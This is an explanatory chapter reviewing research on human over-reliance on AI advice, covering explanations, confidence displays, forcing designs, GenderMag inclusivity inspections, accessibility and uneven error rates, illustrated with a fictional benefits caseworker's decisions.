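An explanation shows the decision-maker why the model gave its advice. Ruth's screen gives a crude one with the words "income mismatch" and "three addresses in two years". Other systems highlight passages in a document, show how much each fact affected the advice, or explain the advice in sentences. The early hope was that people would notice faulty reasoning and reject advice based on it.

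Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) that explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct, as Communications of the ACM reports in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggest that this happens because evaluating every explanation is hard work, so people instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation improves.

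Vasconcelos and colleagues reported more hopeful results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). This fits the earlier calculation, in which a ten-minute check was no longer worthwhile once the model became more accurate. The words "income mismatch" save Ruth almost no time, but an explanation that took her straight to the two conflicting payroll entries might cut the check to three minutes, making it worthwhile again.

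People also have to read an explanation for it to reduce over-reliance. In *Preference for Explanations* (2025), Alex Chan of Harvard Business School had participants act as loan officers, deciding on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions of default. People avoided examining the AI's reasons when those reasons caused moral discomfort, according to a summary quoted in *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026).

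### Fluent reasons from language models

A language model can write a convincing explanation for almost any answer, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached that answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes a plausible explanation, which makes sense to the reader, from a faithful one, which reflects the computation behind the answer. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can hide the error the reader is looking for.

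In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Both groups with AI outperformed the people working alone. Adding reasons made evaluators follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions more than the recommendations alone did.

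An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), traces the extra compliance to subjective criteria. On these, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons, while reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts. Perhaps this is because evaluators can check a factual claim against the application but can't check a well-phrased opinion about its quality in the same way. A later version, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), reports that reasons led evaluators to reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. This result treats the panel's view as correct, though panels can also misjudge unusual ideas.

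In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people online to predict whether a student had passed a course, or whether someone earned more than a given income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and three-quarters also saw written reasons in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The reasons had no detectable effect on accuracy. Neutral reasons significantly raised acceptance of the predictions, and in an exploratory analysis, acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. Participants learned the correct answer after every decision, and Berger and colleagues thought explanations might help when people get such feedback. However, twenty cases may be too few for people to learn from it.

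In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, which could be due to chance. Accuracy improved, but the researchers found no sign that explanations affected responses to right and wrong advice differently. The group given the most information decided correctly 66.9 per cent of the time, below the 75 per cent they would have reached by always accepting the AI's advice.

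The best result for written reasons comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right.

| What people saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Questions right |
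|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who read the AI's reasons accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so they judged the advice better. They were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60 per cent, though they still missed more than half of its errors. Each group had only 20 people. The paper prints the same test statistic for corrections as for overall accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. Comparisons between pairs of groups separately support the gain in accuracy.

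The same researchers found no such benefit on abstract picture puzzles. In one experiment, 27 people answered unaided, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0 per cent unaided, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81.

Vasconcelos and colleagues' account would explain the difference between the tasks. A logic question includes all its premises, so a reader can check each step of an argument against them. A reader checking a sentence about a picture puzzle more or less has to solve the puzzle. Ruth's files contain both kinds of claim. She can check "the employer's letter gives different hours" in a minute, but she has no way to check "this application resembles past errors".

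Other evidence favours giving people something to check. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from a language model raised reliance, while links to sources helped people reject its wrong answers. Mishra and colleagues report that the same study found visible inconsistencies within an explanation lowered reliance specifically on wrong answers. A caseworker might therefore gain more from seeing the payroll record itself than from a paragraph about it.

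### Displayed confidence

The screen can show the model's confidence instead of reasons, either as a percentage or as a probability for each possible answer. This is meant to help people see which recommendations need a closer look. It works only if the model is right in about nine in ten of the cases it marks "90 per cent", and if its confidence varies enough to single out the doubtful ones. The display is easy to add, but checking that the figures are accurate requires past cases with known answers.

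An earlier experiment by Marusich and colleagues, *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2024), found that showing a model's uncertainty led to better decisions than showing its prediction alone. In the LSAT results, however, people who saw probabilities accepted 7.5 percentage points fewer right answers than those who saw only the answer, and corrected 7.5 points more wrong ones. They seem to have accepted the AI's answers less often whether right or wrong, and because the AI was right more often than wrong, their accuracy was slightly lower. With 20 people in each group, the whole difference could be due to chance.

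On the picture puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5 per cent of the AI's errors, while people who saw written reasons corrected 16.2 per cent. This difference fell just short of statistical significance. The two groups received advice from different models, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

Cohen and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if software had used the probabilities directly. Their rule kept the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far apart, and the participant's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5 per cent instead of 60.5. The rule is a simple form of deferral, applied to answers that people had already given, and it would need a fresh trial. But the result suggests that people did not use all the useful information in the probabilities.

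Language models can also express doubt in words. *Is That Clear?* cites another study by Kim and colleagues (2024), which found that people rely less on an answer that begins with something like "I'm not sure". Whether this improves decisions depends on whether the model hedges mainly when it is wrong. A model that hedged on every answer would only make people more sceptical.

### Required first answers and delayed advice

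Doctors and pilots use checklists and compulsory pauses, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, to interrupt habits of thought. Buçinca and colleagues adapted the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was sometimes wrong.

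One group had no AI. Two saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, and one of these also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The remaining three groups met a forcing design:

- People in the first-answer group chose for themselves, then saw the suggestion and could change their choice.
- Those in the delay group waited 30 seconds, behind a message that the AI was processing the image.
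- Those in the on-demand group saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the two ordinary explanation screens, but people still followed wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better alone. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an office that chose its software by staff satisfaction survey could easily pick the screen that protects applicants least.

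The reduction in over-reliance concerns only the meals where the AI was wrong, so it could reflect either better judgement or a general reluctance to accept advice. There is reason to suspect reluctance when people are required to answer first. In the clinical studies described earlier, doctors who had just committed to a diagnosis rejected a great deal of correct advice. But Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people decided better when they saw the AI's advice after making an unaided decision. Answering first probably helps most where people would otherwise accept almost any advice, though it also takes more of Ruth's time.

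A delay takes less time. Thirty seconds on each of 1,000 files adds up to a little over eight hours, though Ruth could spend that time on her email instead of the file. The message about processing was also false, because the AI was simulated. An office that wanted a pause would do better to describe it as one. Giving advice only on request avoids both drawbacks, but a caseworker who always clicks the button at once still sees the advice before forming a judgment.

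### Who benefits from being made to think

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the forcing designs helped everyone equally by measuring participants' need for cognition, a fairly stable trait reflecting how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People high in this trait gained more from the designs, on average, than people low in it. In a benefits office, such designs could improve decisions on average but change little for applicants whose caseworkers are low in the trait.

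Later work gives this finding some support. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing prompts failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. The prompts again worked less well for this group, but this time they did not help on average either. *Communications of the ACM* mentions a study of 1,000 students at Beijing Normal University, in which a general willingness to think hard mattered more to how students treated ChatGPT's answers than a wish to find out whether particular claims were true. That result also fits the finding, but the study did not test forcing prompts.

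Researchers can't randomly assign need for cognition, so its apparent effect may partly reflect education or familiarity with the task. The cause matters because training can supply knowledge more easily than it can change how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca's group has also built a system that asks probing questions to estimate how heavily each user relies on the AI, and intervenes more with those who rely on it most. This would spare Ruth unnecessary interruptions.

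### Arguments without a recommendation

Tim Miller's *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes a larger change called evaluative AI, in which software sets out evidence without recommending anything. For Marta's file, Ruth would see no score or red band, so she could no longer start from the machine's conclusion and work backwards. The screen would list the employer's letter and the varying hours on the form under "pay", and the income mismatch and the three addresses under "investigate".

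Because the software recommends nothing, Ruth cannot accept a wrong recommendation, so measured over-reliance is zero by definition. The design can only be judged by comparing how many right decisions people make with it and with ordinary advice. Most of the available evidence comes from similar designs. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw several options to consider chose the best treatment less often than those who saw a single recommendation. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people relied on wrong answers less when the AI gave a partial solution than when it gave no explanation, and least when it gave a complete solution.

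*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma and colleagues, 2025) had a more favourable result. It tested a system that asked people for their opinion on each aspect of a decision and then discussed the points of conflict with them. Mishra and colleagues report that it improved appropriate reliance compared with conventional explanations. But the system still presented its own opinions, so the improvement may have come more from the discussion than from holding back recommendations.

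Arguments on both sides take longer to read than a red risk band. They can also imply a recommendation, since five reasons to investigate a claim beside one reason to pay it will push most readers toward investigating, just as a high risk score would. If the designers require the two lists to be equally long, a language model will readily make up weak reasons to fill the shorter one.

### Second opinions

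An office can show Ruth a second opinion beside the model's, from a colleague or another model. If the two differ, she has a reason to look harder. Lu, Wang and Yin tested this in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024). According to Smith School of Business' *Why Humans and AI Assistants Need Relationship Advice*, people who always saw a second opinion with the AI's recommendation relied less on the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right, as in the "less acceptance" row of the invented table. When people could choose when to ask a peer, the second opinion showed some potential to reduce over-reliance without the matching rise in under-reliance. Asking only when in doubt may reserve the extra scepticism for the cases that need it, and it takes up less of the colleague's time.

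Showing people separate AI opinions can increase over-reliance when those opinions agree. In the used-car experiment, some participants saw only the AI's overall advice, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent but reduced rejection of wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. Showing the verdicts had almost no effect when they conflicted.

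The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the AI was right, but participants treated it as confirmation anyway. In a working system, disagreement may well be a useful sign of error, but this study could not test whether people would learn to use it. Both verdicts also came from the same model and could share its mistakes. A second model trained on the same 4,000 benefit files would also fail to account for late payroll reports, and its agreement about Marta would only have made Ruth more confident. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, but they have not tested this.

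### Training with known errors

The office could also train caseworkers before they handle live cases. A trainer would collect old files with known answers, including some that the model got wrong. Ruth would decide each one with the model's advice on the screen, then see the correct answer. If the model's errors follow a pattern, she should start to recognise it.

The evidence for teaching people about a model's particular faults is indirect. Berger and colleagues' comparison of experiments with and without feedback offers weak support. Mishra and colleagues list information about an AI's pattern of accuracy among the few interventions that have helped people tell good advice from bad. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching did. That teaching covered general errors of reasoning, while lessons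 about one model's faults give people something more definite to look for.

Trainers need to choose the mix of practice files carefully. If the model's advice is wrong on 10 per cent of files, a set of 20 contains about two errors, too few to reveal a pattern. A trainer could fill half the set with errors, but Ruth might then think the model is wrong half the time and start rejecting good advice. She would see about 20 errors if she practised on 200 files at the true rate, but at ten minutes each, that would take more than 33 hours. A trainer can shorten the practice by grouping the errors by cause and telling her how common each one is. The rule "When the flag rests on an income mismatch, compare the payroll dates" would have helped Marta and still let Ruth accept the flag on the house painter. Such lessons also go out of date. If the office later adds a field for late payroll reports, Ruth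 will keep looking for a mistake the model no longer makes.

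## Designing decision tools for people who solve problems differently

Prompts that force people to think help those who enjoy effortful thinking more than they help others, and ordinary interfaces can also affect users differently. In *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants*, Kerr, Parasrampuria and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students write, debug and tidy code with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that proposes code. Students who were confident with computers mostly kept to their own plan, and some were annoyed when Copilot suggested a different one. Nearly all the less confident students adopted Copilot's approach instead of their own, handed it tasks that seemed beyond them, or trusted it because they doubted themselves.

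Copilot applies a change with one keystroke and removes it with another. Students comfortable with risk accepted a change, ran the tests and undid it if something broke. Cautious students wanted to know what a change would do before accepting it, but the usual way to find out was to apply it. Some declined changes they were unsure of, while others kept them and stayed unsure. Copilot's explanations were in a separate panel and were often long. Students who like to read everything before acting read them, though one complained that this would take longer than doing the task. Others skipped the explanations and trusted any code that passed its tests.

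Kerr and colleagues observed the students' behavior but did not compare their performance, so their study doesn't show which habits led to more mistakes. The same screen could still cause opposite errors in different people. If Ruth's office filled in a provisional decision on every file, an unsure caseworker might leave a wrong one in place, while a confident colleague might replace a right one, and the office's average acceptance rate could look normal despite both errors.

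### The GenderMag method

GenderMag (Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier) is a method for finding such problems before users do. A team inspects its own software from the perspective of an invented user, called a persona. The method's three personas represent different combinations of five problem-solving styles.

| Style | Abi | Pat | Tim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk | Averse | Averse | Tolerant |
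| Confidence with computers (self-efficacy) | Lower than peers | Medium | Higher than peers |
| Motivation for using technology | To get a task done | To get a task done | Enjoys technology itself |
| Processing information | Gathers everything relevant, then acts | As Abi | Acts on the first promising item |
| Learning new software | Follows a set process | Tinkers and reflects | Tinkers, sometimes to excess |

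Risk here includes wasted time and poor work as well as lost data. Self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at a task, matters most when something goes wrong, because people with low self-efficacy tend to blame themselves and give up, while those with high self-efficacy blame the software and try again.

The team can change a persona's age, job, pronouns and background, but not the five styles. It then picks a task, breaks it into smaller goals and actions, and asks three questions along the way:

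- Will Abi have thought of this smaller goal as a step towards the main one?
- Will Abi know what to do here, and do it?
- Having done the right thing, will Abi be able to tell, and see that it brought the main goal closer?

Each answer is yes, no or maybe, with a reason. If the answer is no or maybe because of one of Abi's styles, the team has found an inclusivity bug, and it can often work out the fix from the style it wrote down. The team should then repeat the exercise with Tim. Abi and Tim are at opposite ends of every range, so the method assumes that a single design serving both will also serve everyone in between.

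### A frost warning for wine growers

Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2025), in *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, followed three teams as they used GenderMag on their own AI products. One team, Team Weather, makes a tool that growers across one US state use to protect their vines from frost. Protection is expensive, and how much cold a vine can survive depends on the day and the variety, so growers need to know on which nights protection is worth the money.

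A machine-learning model predicts the temperature at which a given variety would lose 10 per cent of its crop. The screen shows this temperature, labelled LTE10, as a yellow line across the coming days, and the forecast low as a blue line. If the yellow line is at −12°C on Thursday and the forecast low is −14°C, a red diamond marks the day as dangerous.

Abi's main goal is to decide whether to protect the vines on Thursday, and to do that she must compare the two lines. Team Weather thought Abi might understand each piece of information on the screen without seeing how the pieces were related. The team also noticed that the screen showed LTE10, while the task concerned LTE50, the temperature at which half the crop would die. A grower who confused the two could think half the crop was at stake instead of a tenth, and pay for protection that wasn't worth its cost. Abi avoids risk and doubts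 her skill with computers, so she might well close the page, whereas Tim might click around until the label made sense.

### Six types of inclusivity bug

Team Game had built a screen that explains how an AI plays a larger version of noughts and crosses, and Team Farm was designing an irrigation dashboard for vineyards. All three teams chose Abi. Together they found 83 inclusivity bugs in the information their AI products presented, and their fixes addressed 47 of them. Anderson and colleagues sorted the bugs into six types.

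| What the user is left asking | Found | Fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this mean? | 27 | 14 | Rows of coloured rectangles showed the game AI's scores with no key, so Team Game added one |
| What does the AI's input have to do with its output? | 9 | 7 | Nothing tied a score to its square on the board, so pointing at either now highlights both |
| Why should I look at this? | 19 | 10 | Soil-sensor graphs gave no hint that they could help with irrigation |
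| Where is the rest of the information? | 9 | 4 | A plot's status read "OK" without saying why |
| What should I do now? | 12 | 8 | A blue rectangle marked when to irrigate, and Team Farm replaced it with a tap icon |
| What has changed? | 7 | 4 | A click changed nothing visible, so Abi would think she had made a mistake |

The "OK" label shows how a small omission can affect a decision. Team Farm expected growers to read it and move on to the next plot, which was dry and needed water. But Abi likes to have the full picture, so she would probably go back to the raw sensor graphs to check whether the label was right, and might never reach the dry plot. Team Farm did not fix this problem.

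These bugs are predictions about an invented person, and no growers took part in the inspections. Afroz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Apply-&lt;x&gt;Mag* that at least 95 per cent of the bugs found in manual inspections turn out to be real, meaning that at least one later user runs into them. That figure doesn't measure how many users run into each bug, or whether any of them makes a wrong decision as a result. The three teams also skipped Tim to save time, so they could have missed problems for users at his end of the range, including any that their own fixes created.

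Inspections take a lot of staff time, so Afroz and colleagues have built a tool that uses a language model to do them. On average, 90 to 99 per cent of the bugs it reported were correct, and it found 82 to 89 per cent of the known ones. It also runs related methods, including one for differences in socioeconomic status. The tool was judged largely against what human inspectors had found, so its results are as uncertain a guide to real users' problems as theirs.

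### When the user doubts the AI

In their first five sessions, the teams used the original GenderMag questions to find 54 bugs, but they never considered that Abi might not believe the AI. A member of Team Game pointed out this gap. When ordinary software goes wrong, the fault lies with the user or the interface, but with an AI product, the AI itself may also be wrong.

Anderson and colleagues first added a question about belief after each action. Team Farm found it confusing and went back to the original version. The researchers then moved the question to before each action, so the team had to consider both the case where Abi believes what the AI has just told her and the case where she doubts it. The team chose an action for each case and asked whether Abi would take it.

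This version of GenderMag-for-AI showed that the frost tool gave Abi nothing to do if she doubted a warning. "The assumption is that you believe me," a member of Team Weather said of the design. A grower who suspects an error but can't investigate it can only obey the warning or ignore it. Ruth is in much the same position when her screen shows "income mismatch" but gives her no way to check the payroll dates.

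The new version found 17 bugs in two sessions, a slightly lower rate than before, though the screens differed. It was useful because it found a kind of bug the teams had been overlooking, one directly related to over-reliance. Two sessions are too few to show how often it would find such bugs elsewhere.

### One interface before and after the fixes

In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) later tested Team Game's product in an experiment with 69 people who had never taken an AI course, most of them students. They randomly assigned sessions to one of two versions, so that 34 people used the original screen and 35 used the one with Team Game's fixes. Everyone watched two AI players compete in three games. Before each of 17 moves, participants predicted what one of the players would do, and afterwards they described any flaws in its reasoning.

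The researchers hoped for a "curb-cut effect", named after the ramps cut into pavements for wheelchair users, which also help people with pushchairs and suitcases. They measured understanding by awarding points for correct statements about the AI and deducting them for incorrect ones. For example, participants gained 15 points for noticing that the AI ignored its opponent's moves and lost 15 for believing that it was learning.

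| Measure | Original screen | Revised screen |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, everyone | 109.1 | 129.1 |
| Understanding, mostly Abi-like users | 112.8 | 141.1 |
| Understanding, women | 99.1 | 127.5 |
| Prediction error (lower is better) | 0.113 | 0.126 |

Abi-like users and women gained the most. Men's scores rose slightly, possibly by chance. Tim-like users improved on average in four of the five styles. The gap between the median scores of men and women shrank by 45 per cent, from 44 points to 24, but the exact figure is unreliable because there were only 36 women and 28 men, split between two versions.

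Predictions seem to have got worse, probably because of a new panel that listed the AI's five best options from its previous move. Participants with the panel chose from that list more often, which helped when the game had changed little and hurt when it had changed a lot. Before one move, the right square was missing from the list, and only 8 of the 35 people with the panel predicted that square, compared with 20 of the 34 without. Hamid and colleagues call this a nuanced case of over-reliance, in which people relied too heavily on an explanation even though nobody was giving them advice.

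The paper reports the gain in understanding as significant (*p* = 0.049) and the loss in prediction as marginal (*p* = 0.089). A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two screens were equally good. For understanding, the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.10, so the evidence that people understood more is no stronger than the evidence that they predicted worse.

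The participants also didn't have to make decisions about anyone. Knowing in general how an AI reasons is a different skill from knowing what it will do next, and Ruth needs a third skill, recognising when the AI is wrong about the file in front of her.

### Explanations that adapt to the reader

A language model could, in principle, write a different explanation for Abi and for Tim. *An LLM's Attempts to Adapt to Diverse Software Engineers' Problem-Solving Styles* (Anderson, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 53 professional software engineers and short programs in COBOL, an old language none of them knew. Each engineer read three explanations by Meta's Llama 3. One was standard, one was written for the engineer's own end of a single problem-solving style, and one was written for the opposite end.

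Matching helped both kinds of learner, engineers with low self-efficacy, and risk-tolerant engineers. It backfired for people who like comprehensive information and, most clearly, for people who enjoy technology for its own sake. The model had addressed some of the second group as COBOL enthusiasts, and one replied that an enthusiast wouldn't ask a language model to explain the code.

All of these results are ratings of feelings, trust, mental effort and usefulness. Nobody tested whether the engineers had understood the programs, and higher trust does not help if the explanation is wrong. One participant admitted that a friendly greeting had improved his opinion of the model even though he noticed the effect. The groups were also very small, with about ten engineers for each style, roughly half at each end.

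The explanation written for people who learn by following a process improved 12 of their average ratings. It also improved 10 of the average ratings from people who learn by tinkering, nearly as many as the version written for tinkerers did. A single well-organised explanation might therefore serve almost everyone, which is the goal of GenderMag anyway, and an office could provide it without profiling its caseworkers.

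### Does the method rely on stereotypes?

A risk-averse persona with little confidence in using computers, often named Abigail, looks a lot like a stereotype of women. One objection is that a team using her will learn to think of women as timid users who need help, even if the method isn't meant to teach that.

GenderMag's researchers reply that the method tests styles and ignores gender identity. Each persona can have a woman's or a man's name (Abigail or Abishek, Timara or Timothy), and Team Farm's Abi was a 49-year-old male farm manager. The link between style and gender is statistical. In Hamid and colleagues' experiment, 67 per cent of women and 43 per cent of men had more Abi-like than Tim-like styles. A designer who built separate screens for women and men would give many people the wrong one, whereas a fix for cautious users helps cautious men as well.

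This addresses the objection to the method's logic better than the worry about how teams will use it in meetings. A team answering the three questions can still picture a woman and reason from its beliefs about women. Afroz and colleagues evidently see this danger, since they required their automated tool to avoid stereotypes. Requiring a written reason tied to one of the five styles gives a team some protection, because a colleague can challenge the reason.

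The labels are also relative. Studies usually call people Abi-like or Tim-like by which side of their own group's median they fall on, so someone who is cautious for a programmer may count as bold among benefits caseworkers. Most people have traits of both, so an office should be wary of sorting its staff into Abis and Tims.

### Checking an AI's output without sight

GenderMag's five styles leave out whether a person can see the screen. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports on interviews with 14 blind people who use screen readers, programs that read the screen aloud. They could not skim a long AI answer for the important step or glance at the result to see whether it had worked. They had to listen, rewind and listen again, and checks that take a sighted person seconds could take them minutes.

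That can reverse the earlier calculation, in which a check worth €24 took Ruth ten minutes and cost €8. If the payroll record is a scanned image, a blind colleague might need forty minutes for the same check, which would cost the office €32, more than the check is worth. He would then have a reason to accept the advice unchecked, unrelated to his judgement, and a readable payroll record would remove it.

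Blind users also lack many of the cues that prompt other people to check. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites research in which blind and low-vision people who believed an image recogniser's answers were almost as certain about the wrong ones as about the right ones. One participant interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) caught a wrong measurement only because they already knew the subject. Blind people often turn to AI because they have no other way to get the information, and that is also when they are least able to check it.

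The usual aids for checking an AI's answers may not help blind people. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) found that explanations of AI decisions rely heavily on charts and other visual formats, and that simpler explanations seemed to work better for people who can't see those formats. Links to sources have helped sighted people reject wrong answers, but opening the linked record may not be a practical check for blind readers, according to *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026), which describes a program that answers their questions about scientific documents. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) reports that most platforms offer blind users few features for spotting errors, such as confidence figures or several possible descriptions of an image.

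Two alternatives look promising. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) proposes showing users where a model's repeated descriptions of the same image differ. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites an experiment in which blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored an image by touch instead of only hearing a caption. Either approach succeeds only if people also keep believing the correct descriptions.

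Most of this research consists of interviews about everyday tasks, and none of it measures how accurately blind caseworkers or doctors decide with AI advice. There is even less evidence on other disabilities. *Dream machine* (2026) mentions a British government study in which workers with ADHD, autism or dyslexia were 25 per cent more satisfied with AI assistants than their colleagues, but satisfaction doesn't show whether they caught the assistants' mistakes.

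### Working in a second language

People who use AI in a second language may have more to check in its answers. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 language models the same requests in more and less fluent English. Less fluent requests got worse answers, although a one-point rise on any of the four-point fluency scales improved the answer by only 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. The less fluent requests were machine-written imitations, and the study did not test whether people notice when answers are worse. In *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026), non-native speakers who used AI for help with new English slang had difficulty judging its imperfect suggestions and overestimated how well they had written.

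A museum experiment counted correct decisions, unlike the Copilot study, the ratings of adapted explanations and the interviews with blind users. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 visitors to a museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. Visitors read her messages in Spanish alongside an English translation, then chose which of two pictures showed where she had been. In one message, she said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which matched a picture of a decorated floor. The translation wrongly used "write" instead of "stepped on", which suggested a wall of handwritten notes.

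Visitors with little or no Spanish made significantly less accurate choices when an error like this changed the meaning. Of the 452 visitors, only the 36 with a high level of Spanish could detect every type of error. Many of the others relied on a translation without being convinced it was right, because they had no way to judge it and no alternative. A warning not to trust the software would have helped them little.

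Fluent readers can be misled too. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) tested bilingual people with advanced skills in the languages they read. These readers relied on confidently worded answers 66 per cent of the time in English and 79 per cent in Japanese. The study did not compare first-language with second-language readers. It suggests, though, that a phrase such as "I'm certain" persuades readers more in some languages than in others, so designers can't test the wording in one language and simply translate it.

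Software can translate its translation back again to help someone who can't read the original, but *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) cites an experiment in which this made people significantly more confident in translations even when it did not improve their decisions. If the letter from Marta's employer had been in Polish, a colleague who reads Polish would have helped Ruth more.

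## Whose cases are misjudged and what human review changes

A colleague who reads Polish can help Ruth with a letter, but nobody at her desk can fix a model that is wrong more often about some applicants than others. The effect of human review on those extra errors depends on which files a person sees and what that person does with them.

### A good average over unequal groups

Suppose a model is right about 95 per cent of most applicants, but about only 75 per cent of a group that makes up 2 per cent of the total. Its average accuracy is

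0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 75% = 94.6%

Among 10,000 applicants, the model misjudges 490 of the 9,800 in the majority (5%) and 50 of the 200 in the small group (25%). Its overall accuracy is still 94.6%, close to the 95% it achieves for the majority.

Builders who judge the model by its average accuracy also have little reason to fix the problem. Raising the small group's accuracy to 95 per cent would add 0.4 points to the average, while raising the majority's from 95 to 95.5 would add 0.49. A small test may not reveal the gap either. A set of 500 files would contain about 10 from the small group, and the model would get two or three of those wrong, compared with none or one at 95 per cent accuracy. That difference could easily be due to chance.

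A learning program does best on people who resemble many others in its past cases. More data can therefore help a small group whose members resemble one another, as might be true of parents with two employers and a late payroll report. Disabled applicants are harder to help this way because they also differ from one another. One might have a recurring illness that stops his earnings for weeks at a time, while another might have a sister who signs her forms and receives her payments. A model could treat both as suspicious for unrelated reasons, and correcting it on one file would not improve its assessment of the other. Reweighting, which Amsterdam tried on its welfare model, makes some past files count for more in training, but it cannot supply a pattern that hardly any files contain. Accessibility Standards Canada's *CAN-ASC-6.2:2025- Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems*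 (2025) gives this mismatch between diverse people and systems built around averages as the reason a standard is urgent.

### What counts as disability

An error rate can only be measured against a right answer, and in disability benefits the designers have to choose that answer. In *Definition drives design*, Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022) take three definitions of disability and imagine the tool for reviewing benefit claims that would result from each.

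| Definition | Where disability lies | What the tool would look for | What it might recommend next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | In a person's health condition or injury | Medical evidence that meets set criteria | More medical screening |
| Social | In the interaction between a person and their surroundings | Limits on what the person can do, and needs that benefits could cover | An assessment of daily functioning |
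| Relational | In relationships, community support and political power | Gaps in support that money could help to fill | Other programmes and services |

A person with diagnosed chronic pain may meet the medical criteria but face few obstacles in daily life with the right medication and support. Someone with severe arthritis may lack a diagnosis that meets those criteria but struggle badly in jobs or buildings that demand a lot of movement. A tool based on medical criteria would favour the first person's claim, while one based on social barriers would favour the second's.

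The choice also affects what an audit can find. If auditors treat the medical criteria as the right answers, they will count a refusal of the person with arthritis as correct. The tool could then be rated 95 per cent accurate for every group while turning away people who need help. Newman-Griffis and colleagues did not build or test these tools, so the argument rests on reasoning. They consider it inappropriate for software to decide eligibility directly, and see its role as sorting and summarising the evidence.

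### When the model refers its doubtful cases

An office could try to protect the small group by sending a caseworker any file where the model's confidence falls below a cut-off. This works only if the model's confidence is low for the people it misjudges. The invented figures below continue the example of 10,000 applicants, with two versions of the small group.

| | Majority | Small group, model wrongly confident | Small group, model rightly unsure |
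|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 9,800 | 200 | 200 |
| Model's errors | 490 | 50 | 50 |
| Files referred | 980 (10%) | 20 (10%) | 120 (60%) |
| Errors among referred files | 343 | 10 | 45 |
| Error rate in files decided automatically | 1.7% | 22.2% | 6.3% |
| Referred although the model was right | 637 (6.5%) | 10 (5%) | 75 (37.5%) |

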